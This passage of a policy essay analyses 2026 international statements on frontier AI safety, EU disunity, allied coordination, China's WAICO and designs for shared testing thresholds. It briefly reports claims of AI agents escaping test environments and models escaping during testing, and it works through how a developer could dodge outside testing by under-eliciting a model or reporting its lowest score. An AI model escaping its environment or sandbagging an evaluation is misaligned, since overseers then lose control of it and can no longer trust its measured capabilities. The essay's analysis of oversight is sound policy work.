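| Harm across borders | Not mentioned | Governments recognise the need for clear legal responsibility |

The Paris Call is more detailed but often less demanding. In its strongest sentence, signatories commit to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards", but national authorities set or recognise those standards, so a country without any would have nothing to enforce. Developers also promised to support outside evaluation only where it is "consistent with existing practices and arrangements", which is close to promising what they already do. Governments write cautious declarations without industry too, so the companies' involvement may not explain the weak wording.

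The Paris promise on shutdowns is useful because it explicitly covers training and internal use, where the AI Act may not apply. It is unclear how far EU law reaches models that developers are still testing, and the summer's incidents began with such models. But the promise is voluntary, and the declaration doesn't provide for anyone to check whether the mechanisms work.

### Who signed which

| | EU members | Other countries |
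|---|---|---|
| Signed both | Finland, Netherlands | Bahrain, Canada, Norway |
| Signed only the Call for Control | Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Ireland, Latvia, Spain | Australia, Iceland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Moldova, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates |
| Signed only the Paris Call | France | Britain, Japan, Sierra Leone |

Altogether, 24 countries signed at least one of the statements. Fifteen of the 20 that signed in September, including Germany, did not sign in November, and neither did von der Leyen or any other EU representative. The lists don't show whether these governments objected to the text, weren't invited or had nobody available that day.

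Nine EU members signed at least one of the two statements and 18 signed neither. Only Finland and the Netherlands signed both. Germany signed one and France the other, while Italy, Poland and Sweden signed neither, so an outsider would find it hard to infer the EU's view from the lists.

### Complaints that the statements have no force

Critics made a similar complaint about both statements. Morten Goodwin, a professor of AI at the University of Agder in Norway, told NRK that the Call for Control had no real power, because a prime minister's signature doesn't determine what an American company develops. Malcolm Langford, a law professor in Oslo, called it a promise to want to make rules and said it contained no treaty, obligation or possibility of sanctions.

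In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed the leaders' calls for pacing and coordination on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, but said the urgency called for practical solutions. After the Paris meeting, the French AI safety group CeSIA said that declaration also lacked force. The signatories did not agree on shared limits for acceptable risk, so each developer can still decide for itself when a model is too dangerous.

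These criticisms are accurate, but the statements may still be useful. Governments rarely agree on binding rules before they agree on what the rules should cover. In climate talks, the Copenhagen Accord was not adopted but later became the basis of the Paris Agreement. A better test is whether the signatories follow up. This is fairly easy to check for the Paris Call, because its signatories promised a public repository of evaluation methods and results in a standard format. If the repository is still empty in a year, that would suggest CeSIA's criticism was too mild.

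Goodwin also argued that Europe regulates too much and innovates too little. That complaint is about European policy in general and would apply at least as strongly to a unified EU position.

### What the loose method gained

The clearest gain from acting without a common EU position was speed. Støre was contacting other leaders by 16 September and had published the Call for Control with 22 signatures by 21 September. Semafor's *EU leaders to discuss AI* (2026) had reported in July that European leaders would hold their first dedicated meeting on AI in October at the earliest. They met in Dublin in mid-November, nearly four months after that report and almost two months after the call.

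The comparison is a bit unfair to the EU. Leaders can agree quickly to a short text that commits them to nothing, and organising a dedicated summit takes longer than answering a text message. If the EU had tried to agree on who would pay for an international institution, or what powers it would have, any procedure would have been slow. But speed still had some value, because the call reached an audience at the UN meetings in New York that a better text would have missed if it had arrived in November.

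The loose method also brought in countries from Africa, Asia, North America and Oceania, though none from Latin America. Eleven of the 20 countries in the September call are European, or twelve counting Türkiye. An EU-led call could have invited the same non-EU countries, but Norway and Canada would then have been responding to the EU's text. Instead, they helped start the effort and recruit for it, which gave them a reason to keep working on it.

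The text also included a demand for access to expertise and evaluation "across all regions," which offered a benefit to countries that don't build frontier AI. This access resembles the technical help that small island states needed in the climate talks. Kenya and South Africa signed, though nobody has shown that the offer persuaded them.

Britain and Japan did not sign in September but joined in Paris. Having two separate efforts may have helped, because a government that disliked the timing or content of the first could still join the second. Britain is a valuable partner for evaluation work because its AI Security Institute has more experience testing frontier models than the EU does. Negotiations among EU members alone would have excluded Britain, although it could have signed the text afterwards.

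Finally, the agreement reached in Paris included both governments and companies. OpenAI and Anthropic control AI systems that no EU government controls, so their promises matter even when vague. But Google and Meta did not join. Google had signed the EU's Code of Practice a year earlier, which suggests that the law behind that code gave it a stronger reason to sign than Macron's invitation did.

### What it lost, and what it would have lacked anyway

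Neither the United States nor China signed either statement, though Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, took part in the Paris discussions. Støre conceded to NRK that both countries would have to be involved for international control to succeed.

The EU's attempts to win President Trump over had also failed, so the lack of a common EU position does not explain this failure. Støre told The Wall Street Journal that he heard Trump saying that only beating China mattered. If that is Trump's view, neither eight nor 27 European signatures would have made much difference in September.

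The lack of binding duties is a more plausible result of disunity, because national leaders can't offer changes to EU market rules on their own. A united EU could have offered to align its testing rules with those of Canada, Japan and Britain, or promised to share the incident reports that the AI Office receives. The eight EU governments in the September call could support such ideas but had no authority to commit the bloc to them.

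Even with the legal power to make such an offer, the EU would have needed months to agree on it, and new legislation if it changed the AI Act. National governments have also been reluctant to go further on the questions that the Paris Call raises. Its signatories recognised the need for clear legal responsibility when AI causes large-scale damage. But the Commission had withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive after national governments showed, as it told Parliament, "a big reluctance" to proceed. EU law on defective products and the AI Act address some of the same issues, but a bloc would find it hard to ask other countries for liability rules that its own members had turned down.

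Working without a common EU position also failed to produce one clear demand. In September, leaders asked for mandatory testing and a possible new institution. By November, three of the EU countries and six others were asking for compatible evaluation and better use of existing networks. These requests don't contradict each other, but a government that wants to avoid the stronger one can point to the weaker one and say it is already cooperating.

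A common EU position would have reduced this problem, though perhaps by settling on the weaker request. If every EU government had needed to approve the text, it might not have included the words "mandatory" and "verification".

The coalitions behind the two AI statements have 24 countries between them, far fewer than the more than 100 members of the High Ambition Coalition in the Paris climate talks. They have not yet agreed on a common text.

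### Looking for an EU line

EU institutions were working on the same problem all autumn. In her annual speech on 16 September, von der Leyen called for pacing frontier models and promised closer cooperation on safety with Canada, Britain and other like-minded countries, Euronews reports. Signing the Call for Control five days later was consistent with that promise, although Britain hadn't signed it.

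The European Parliament debated global AI governance on 22 October. Soares (2026), in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*, describes broad support for talking to both the United States and China. Michael McNamara, an Irish member, said that Europe had to start talking to people it disagreed with. But members had different ideas of what those talks should produce:

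- Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member, wanted a binding treaty on AI restraint, modelled on arms control. It would build on the Hiroshima AI Process, an effort that the G7 group of rich democracies began in 2023.
- Axel Voss, a German conservative, proposed international inspections like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency, along with mandatory testing, incident reporting and liability rules.
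- Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, wanted the EU to convene a global forum with the United States, China and other technological powers.

Earlier that month, Parliament's constitutional affairs committee had backed an agreement inspired by the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Jozef Síkela, the commissioner for international partnerships, was less specific. He listed forums where talks were already under way, including the G7, the G20 and the UN, and said the EU wanted to cooperate on evaluation, verification and security.

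The sharpest disagreement was about Europe's own approach to AI. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, accused the Greens and Socialists of living on a "different planet" for wanting more regulation while European developers fell behind. She argued that Europe must lead in developing AI to shape the global rules. Lagodinsky replied that AI agents were already escaping from test environments. This division matters abroad because a foreign government that dislikes European proposals can find members of the European Parliament who partly agree with it. But Parliament doesn't set the EU's negotiating mandate, so these divisions don't show what ministers would accept.

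At their meeting in Dublin, EU leaders discussed how to build a European AI industry and how to develop the technology responsibly, according to Euronews' *EU leaders discuss how to boost Europe's AI industry* (2026). Their guests were Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who has become one of its best-known critics. Combining the two subjects is sensible for a government, but it makes a common position harder to reach because each member can weigh safety against industry differently.

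The Democrats' victories in the US midterm elections then gave Brussels another reason to try. According to the Financial Times report that Uuk summarises, von der Leyen said that working with Congress offered a chance to discuss global governance, though it would take time. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said the EU was pursuing the issue through the G7, the G20 and the UN. She warned that incidents like the attack on Hugging Face often crossed borders and would probably happen again.

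The approach to Congress resembles what Putnam found at the Bonn summit, where foreign demands helped politicians who already wanted the same policy at home. It could work, especially if American voters' concerns about AI last. But Congress can't negotiate an international agreement for the president, so the approach may bring domestic American rules closer to Europe's without producing a global pact.

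Around 1 December, EU technology ministers called for a global agreement on AI safety, responding to new warnings from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Charter 97's *В ЕС предложили заключить глобальное соглашение о безопасности ИИ* (2026), which relays a Politico report, describes what several of them wanted:

| Who | What they emphasised |
|---|---|
| Zoltán Tanács, Hungary | A single EU position and an EU initiative for an international agreement |
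| Anne Le Hénanff, France | A more active European role in writing international rules |
| Liisa-Ly Pakosta, Estonia | A global approach to AI propaganda and autonomous weapons |
| Dariusz Standerski, Poland | More investment and automatic responses to cyberattacks, because laws alone aren't enough |
| Henna Virkkunen, European Commission | Stronger cybersecurity, and coordination between governments and business |

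The ministers seem to share a goal, but they had not agreed on a text. Tanács asked for an agreed negotiating position two weeks after the Dublin meeting, which suggests the meeting had not produced one. Some of the ministers' differences also make a common mandate harder to agree. Pakosta raised autonomous weapons, which largely fall outside the EU's powers over AI, while Standerski was talking mostly about Europe's own defences.

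Hungary's role suggests that the lists of signatories are a limited guide to governments' positions. It signed neither statement, yet its minister made the clearest public case for a united position. In October it had also proposed letting independent experts evaluate the work of frontier AI laboratories. Hungary, one of the 18 missing members, therefore probably wanted more than some of the governments that signed.

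### Canada's board and Britain's G20 plan

These efforts could converge on a proposal from outside the EU, Carney's global "technology stability" body, which would help set norms and constraints. An open letter from CeSIA and two other groups, joined by researchers and members of the European Parliament, asked EU leaders in November to support it under the name Technology Stability Board.

The name resembles that of the Financial Stability Board, which Carney chaired from 2011 to 2018. The G20, a forum of large economies, set up that board after the 2008 financial crisis. It writes standards that aren't legally binding, and its members review how well the others apply them. American and Chinese authorities belong to it. France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain have their own seats, as do the European Commission and the European Central Bank.

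If Canada's proposal followed that model, EU governments could agree on a common position without giving up their separate voices, which would avoid the loss in Harsanyi's paradox. But the board would rely on members choosing to comply, which was also the main weakness of the autumn's statements. A bank regulator can at least turn an international standard into national law, and most countries don't yet have an equivalent regulator for frontier AI.

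Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said in September that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during his country's G20 presidency in 2027. This may be why Britain didn't sign the Call for Control, since a government that hopes to mediate has some reason to avoid joining one side. Britain did sign a statement in Paris seven weeks later, so it evidently didn't consider every such statement a problem.

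The G20 is attractive because the United States, China and India are all members. France, Germany and Italy belong individually and the EU has its own seat, so European governments would again speak both separately and together. Of the 19 countries in the G20, eight signed at least one of the autumn's statements, and only Canada signed both. The G20 works by consensus, so Burnham would also need the agreement of the other eleven, which include the United States, China, India, Russia and Saudi Arabia.

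## Should allied governments coordinate their positions on frontier AI safety?

Allied governments could agree on a position before they take proposals to a forum such as the G20. The group would probably include the EU's members, Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Australia. The role of the United States is less clear. It is allied with most of these countries but also hosts most of the leading developers, so it could either join the group or be the government the group is trying to persuade.

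The case for coordinating depends on five premises:

1. Together, the allies control something that the developers, the US government or the Chinese government need.
2. Without coordination, those companies and governments would play the allies off against each other.
3. The allies can agree as fast as AI changes.
4. Their common position won't sink to the level of the most reluctant member.
5. Other countries won't respond by forming a rival bloc.

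How much it matters if one of these is false depends on what the allies are trying to do. Appointing a single negotiator makes sense only if nearly all of them are true, but exchanging test results could be worthwhile even if most are false.

### Groups that already exist

The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Britain and the United States, and the EU takes part in its meetings. In 2023 its Hiroshima AI Process produced principles and a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. But the G7 has no permanent staff and can't make binding rules, and all seven governments have to agree on a text. They don't always act together on AI. The Dutch government's published list of signatories to November's Paris Call includes only four of the seven.

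Government testing bodies have had their own network since November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. It was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025, when it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and Britain took over as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations*.

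The United States also leads Pax Silica, a group concerned with supply chains for chips, minerals and other things AI depends on. *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026) reports that Argentina, Germany and the Netherlands joined in June 2026, bringing it to more than 20 supporters. In November, the United States, India and eight other countries signed a further declaration on protecting these supply chains (Deccan Chronicle, *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains*, 2026).

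| Group | Members | What it can decide |
|---|---|---|
| G7 | Seven countries, with the EU taking part | Joint statements and voluntary codes, by consensus |
| International network of testing institutes | Nine countries and the EU | Guidance on how to test models |
| Pax Silica | The United States and more than 20 supporters | Cooperation on supply chains, with five working groups set up in November |

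None of these groups can make a developer submit a model for testing. The November declaration imposes no trade restrictions for now, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026).

### What the US government wants

The Trump administration treats AI mainly as a competition. Its 2025 AI Action Plan described "a race to achieve global dominance", as quoted in the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026). At a summit in India in February 2026, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected global governance of AI and promoted American technology as a way for other countries to gain "real AI sovereignty" (White House, *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). In Shenzhen in November, Trump repeated his opposition to global rules.

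At home, the administration has moved some way towards outside testing. Under a voluntary framework that followed an executive order of 2 June, companies can give the government a new model up to 30 days before release. The framework's capability threshold is classified, according to *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026). In September, a group of policy advocates asked Trump to publish the framework (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

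On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's preferred name for AI). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page pact with "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Trump called it "morally binding". His AI adviser, David Sacks, presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety, while Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei called it only "a start". Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026).

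American companies have already accepted independent evaluation in principle, so it would be easier for allied governments to demand that than to demand a say in who does the evaluating and what happens afterwards.

The administration is also willing to discuss safety with China directly. In September the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). After Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said the two leaders had agreed that major military operations should always involve a human decision (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting doesn't describe any specific safety mechanism (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*,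 2026). As with the 2014 climate deal, the two largest powers are dealing with each other first, and the allies may have to work with whatever those two agree on.

### Do the allies have anything to bargain with?

The EU can make safety conditions a requirement for selling in Europe, and it would have more leverage if other allied markets did the same. Advocates of a tougher approach also point to chip-making equipment, because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Why the EU needs an AI foreign policy* suggests using exports of this technology to gain access to computing power.

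RAND Europe's *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* is more sceptical, finding that Europe has limited leverage over the AI supply chain. The EU controls 5% of the world's AI computing capacity, compared with about 75% for the United States and 15% for China, according to *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*. Experts consulted for the European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings* called for a clear assessment of Europe's leverage, which suggests that nobody has yet made a convincing one.

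The US government has pressured the Netherlands over ASML, but the Dutch have not used ASML as leverage against the United States. CERRE's *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* (2026) describes how American officials pushed the Dutch to stop exporting advanced machines to China, over ASML's objections. The officials then sought controls on components, which would have affected the German suppliers Zeiss, Trumpf and BASF.

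A threat to withhold ASML's machines from American chip supply chains would also be hard to carry out. ASML relies on American technology, including light sources from its subsidiary in San Diego, so the US government could retaliate. Machines chipmakers already own would keep running for some time, and Europe needs the chips too.

Coordination doesn't create this leverage either, because the Netherlands already has it and no other ally can undercut the Dutch by offering a similar machine. The other allies could protect the Netherlands, for example by sharing its losses if the United States punished it for refusing a request. But none has much reason to promise this without getting something in return.

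The allies' other assets are weaker. The allies train many AI researchers, but democratic governments can't easily stop them from taking jobs in California. Britain's testing expertise is useful to developers, but they can decline to submit their models, as Anthropic did in September.

There is also disagreement about what the allies should ask for. Much of the literature on leverage is about getting access to frontier models and treats safety testing as a separate concern. *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026), written by a group of independent experts, treats guaranteed access as crucial and concentrates on foreign models because a European one would be so expensive. Anton Leicht, an AI policy researcher, estimates that an allied frontier model would cost about $500 billion over four years, plus $100 billion for every six months of delay (*Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid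 losing everything*).

An ally that uses its bargaining power to secure a supply of American models has less left to negotiate safety conditions, and it may not want to annoy its supplier. The allies seem to have enough leverage to affect products sold in their own markets, but probably not enough to make the United States or China accept limits on development at home.

### Would others play the allies off against each other?

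Pax Silica partly supports this worry. Jacob Helberg, the American official who runs it, said that members must be "fundamentally aligned with the United States on broader geopolitical issues", according to Science|Business' *Pax Silica is an attempt to circumvent China*. Julia Hess, a researcher at the Berlin think tank Interface, said the United States was using membership to press the EU to relax its regulations. The Netherlands stayed out when the group was launched in December 2025, but both it and Germany joined at a summit the following June. There the United States also presented a "Declaration on AI Opportunity" that favoured growth over restrictions.

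This resembles the open skies deals, which the United States signed with European governments separately. But the EU started enforcing the AI Act's rules for frontier models on schedule, so the two governments evidently did not, or could not, trade those rules away.

The best objection to coordination is that some governments may do better on their own. Chatham House describes a strategy in which a middle power aligns fully with the United States or China and gets access, security and lower costs in return, without having to build alliances with other middle powers. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has received offers of this kind from OpenAI, including nationwide access to its chatbot. The UAE also signed September's Call for Control, so a close relationship with an American developer doesn't prevent a government from asking for safety rules, at least in a nonbinding text.

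The weakness of this strategy is that the supplier can withdraw access. As Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) points out, alignment doesn't guarantee access to the most advanced models. The US order of June 2026 against foreign access to Anthropic's newest models made no exception for allies. The government later restored access to Mythos 5 only for approved American government bodies and participants in Anthropic's Project Glasswing, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. But a united group of allies might have lost access too.

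How easily an outsider can divide the allies also depends on the subject. A developer that wants a respected government to test its model needs only one or two institutes, so institutes could compete for access by accepting more secrecy or less testing time, much as A and B undercut each other in the bargaining example. Agreeing on minimum terms for testing would help them all. They have less to gain from uniting on incident reporting, where no country's information can replace another's.

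### Can the allies agree fast enough?

The testing network took about 20 months to complete its first guidance on good practice. Anthropic released three versions of Mythos in the five months from April to September 2026. At that rate, every new model could easily pass a test for dangerous capabilities by the time governments agreed on it.

The comparison is somewhat unfair because the network had no deadline and its guidance covers difficult technical questions. But legally binding rules would take even longer because parliaments would have to approve them.

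Governments can get round much of this by agreeing on a procedure and letting somebody else set the numbers. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, lets its members speed up the phase-out of a chemical by a two-thirds vote if they can't reach consensus. The change binds all of them without a new treaty. Similarly, the AI Act lets the Commission change, without a new law, the amount of computing above which a model is presumed risky.

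Shared thresholds require governments to trust whoever sets them, and governments are less likely to do so where national security is at stake. The US government won't publish even its own threshold. Allies may be slow to agree on a procedure, but they could still make fast decisions once they have one, so speed seems a less serious obstacle than their lack of leverage.

### Would the most reluctant government set the level?

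The case for coordination depends largely on whether the group includes the United States. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, the United States and Britain declined to sign a declaration that about 60 countries supported, including China and India. A group that needed American consent would have had no joint position on the declaration.

The testing network may have moved towards American preferences, though this is hard to prove. The United States removed "safety" from its own institute's name six months before the network did the same. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, said that the network's early consensus on testing reflected much of the American institute's work, and that the institute would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests". The British government instead attributed the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The institutes are also good at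 measurement, so narrowing the agenda may have been sensible regardless of what the Americans wanted.

In September 2026, under the American presidency, the G20 produced *The AI Prosperity Compact*, which emphasises productivity and industrial growth. Members would have found it much harder to agree on a text about frontier risks in that setting.

Allies could take a stronger position without the United States, but it would have less effect on the companies that matter most. The remaining allies also disagree with each other. Soares reports that in the European Parliament's October debate, Arba Kokalari wanted Europe to focus on catching up, while the German Green Alexandra Geese said that technology "cannot be governed by a blog post". Geese was referring to Amodei's public warnings about advanced AI.

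The premise is therefore false for any group that decides everything by consensus. The allies can reduce the problem by voting, or by letting willing members do more than the agreed minimum. The second option is probably easier, since few governments outside the EU would accept being outvoted on AI.

### Would other countries form a rival bloc?

China has already founded an international AI body, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2026). At least seven more signed on 31 July (Fudan University, 2026), and SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) lists 37 members in all, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa and Kenya. A Council of members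 makes the decisions and a Secretariat carries them out.

SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that these countries account for nearly half of the world's territory and population. The population figure looks too high, because the members have about 3.3 billion people, roughly 40% of the world's total. More than two in five of them live in China.

WAICO's priorities are training, technical cooperation and matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it. These fit China's wider position. Since 2023 the Chinese government has argued that each state should decide how to use AI within its borders, that developing countries should share in the benefits of AI, and that the UN should have the central role in governing it. The government also promotes China's cheap open models as a public good. Xi has called for shared rules and technical standards and for keeping AI under human control,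 but WAICO's founding documents contain much more about spreading the technology than about testing it.

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organisation in July 2025, more than a year before the Call for Control and the Paris Call, so allied safety policy is not to blame for it. PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* (2026) places its creation in the context of American export controls on chips and models, which the Chinese government describes as an attempt to maintain technological dominance. But analysts quoted in The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describe it as a body for developing countries outside Western frameworks, including the AI Act and the G7 process. Closed Western groups probably made China's offer more attractive even if they didn't prompt it.

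Membership isn't exclusive either. Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa joined WAICO in July and signed the Call for Control two months later. Kenya also belongs to the network of testing institutes. The Western and Chinese efforts offer different things to governments like these, which have no obvious reason to choose between them.

India hasn't aligned itself with either side on safety rules, though it works closely with the United States on technology. It hosted the February summit and signed the Pax Silica declaration, but it hasn't joined WAICO or the testing network, and it signed neither of the autumn's safety statements. In *Brokerage in the Black Box*, Tran (2026) calls middle powers that can move between the American and Chinese sides "technological swing states" and argues that researchers have underestimated their influence. A coalition that wants India to join will probably need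 to let it help write the rules.

Many African governments seem to care more about being able to use AI at all. Thirteen of WAICO's members, more than a third, are African. In *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* (Carnegie Endowment, 2026), Jane Munga argues that African developers choose models for practical reasons of affordability, access and agency. A testing requirement that raised prices or delayed releases would hurt them, though they would also be badly exposed to an AI-assisted cyberattack.

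Latin American governments have mostly divided according to their wider alliances. Argentina joined Pax Silica, while Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua and Venezuela were founding members of WAICO. No Latin American country signed the Call for Control or the Paris Call. Modern Diplomacy's *Caught in the AI crossfire* (2026) describes a fear that countries such as Brazil will become sources of data and testing grounds for foreign companies, and gradually lose control of their own policies. Safety rules written entirely by rich countries could easily add to that fear.

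Some Chinese commentators believe China's partnerships are already working. They claimed that the United States sought AI talks because it feared losing ground after the Shanghai conference (Asia Times, 2026). They have an obvious reason to say so, and the American cyber incidents of the summer explain the talks at least as well. But if they are even partly right, a rival group can help bring about safety negotiations as well as obstruct them.

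### Four ways to agree on a testing threshold

"Coordination" could mean anything from appointing a single negotiator to issuing a joint press release. To see how these differ, suppose the allies want outsiders to test any model that reaches a certain level of hacking ability before its release.

Allied governments could use an exercise like the British institute's simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. The developer would first run the exercise on its own model. If the model completed the attack in at least 30% of attempts, an independent body would test it more thoroughly.

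The number of attempts affects whether a model that should trigger outside testing does so. Suppose the threshold is a 30% success rate and the model's true rate is 40%. If the developer makes only ten attempts, the model has a 17% chance of succeeding fewer than three times and avoiding outside testing. With 100 attempts, the chance of falling below 30% is less than 2%. A developer that ran three sets of ten and reported only the lowest score would avoid outside testing 42% of the time. It could also lower the score by giving the model less computing power or worse tools.

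A threshold is therefore of little use without rules for measuring models against it. The network's first guidance covers which settings to use when running a model, how to score its answers, how much effort to put into drawing out its abilities, and which logs to keep, as Britain's AI Security Institute explains in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

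Governments would also disagree about the threshold. For example, three allies might want outside testing to begin when a model's success rate reaches 10%, 30% and 50%, respectively. A lower threshold is stricter because it subjects more models to testing.

With a single negotiator, the allies would give one person or body a mandate to agree on a threshold with the US government and the developers. If the three governments needed unanimity, the most reluctant could hold the mandate at 50%, and the model with a 40% success rate would not be tested anywhere. If they voted by majority, the mandate would be 30% and the model would qualify for testing. The American threshold is secret, so the negotiator might not know how far apart the two sides were.

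If the allies shared a single negotiator, a developer couldn't look for an easier deal with one of them, and the negotiator could offer access to all their markets at once. Sergey Lagodinsky's proposal for a binding AI restraint treaty would suit this approach. But outside the EU the allies have no institution that could negotiate for them, and creating one would take years. Britain and Japan would also have to give up negotiating for themselves, which could lower the group's bargaining power where every government's consent is needed.

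Under a **common minimum**, the allies would agree on the weakest threshold that any of them may use, and each could set a stricter one. In the example, the minimum would be 50%, but the other two governments could keep their thresholds of 10% and 30%. Both would require outside testing of the model with a 40% success rate. If either had a large enough market, the developer would probably do the test once and use the result everywhere.

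This stops the reluctant government from weakening the others' rules, and still has some effect on that government if it previously had no rule. However, developers could face several different thresholds and release a model first where the rules were loosest. EU members would also have to act mostly through EU law, so the EU would in effect join as one participant.

To share test results, allied governments' AI safety institutes would agree on the exercise, the number of attempts and the format of the results. One institute could then test a model and tell the others that it succeeded in, for example, 40% of attempts. Each government would decide how to respond, without having to agree with the others on a threshold or a diplomatic position. The institutes could also warn each other if a model escaped during testing, even if their governments disagreed about regulation.

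Siyi Liu's *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (2026) argues for small partnerships in which countries contribute different strengths. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* similarly argues for pooling capabilities that need scale while each country keeps control of how it uses AI, though mainly for economic reasons. The AI safety institutes already have ties, and the United States is a member of their network.

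The approach depends heavily on developers' cooperation and on trust between governments. Canada's institute has argued that evaluators should be as open as possible but withhold sensitive material, such as data that could help someone carry out a cyberattack. The EU's scientific and ethics advisers want Europe to be able to evaluate AI independently of companies and non-European governments (Ethics Advice Mechanism, *The next phase of artificial intelligence*). That independence is a reasonable precaution after the events of June, but it means paying for some tests twice.

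In **an open statement**, governments would declare that independent experts should test models with dangerous capabilities before release, and any country could sign. The text would probably not specify the success rate at which a model is covered, because governments disagree on it, so it would be unclear whether a model with a 40% success rate was included. But a statement takes days or weeks instead of years, and it can attract countries outside allied institutions, such as Kenya and South Africa.

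| Form of coordination | What governments have to agree on | What happens to a model with a 40% success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Single negotiator | One threshold and a mandate | Escapes testing if the mandate needs unanimity; qualifies under majority voting, if the other side accepts |
| Common minimum | The weakest threshold that any member may use | The two stricter governments require testing |
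| Shared testing and reporting | Methods, and what to share | Every government learns the result and decides for itself |
| Open statement | A general principle | Nothing automatic |

The allies can pursue more than one of these options. September's Call for Control was already an open statement. Shared testing is the natural next step, because a common minimum would be easy to evade until governments agreed on how to measure success. Governments could then write the minimum into their own laws, starting with the countries that are ready.

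The difficulty would come once test scores had legal consequences. The United States may be comfortable in a network that publishes advice on measurement, but less comfortable in one whose results could keep an American model out of Europe or Japan. If it left, the remaining institutes would lose their best-connected member. The network could reduce that risk by continuing to publish methods and results while governments set the legal thresholds outside it.
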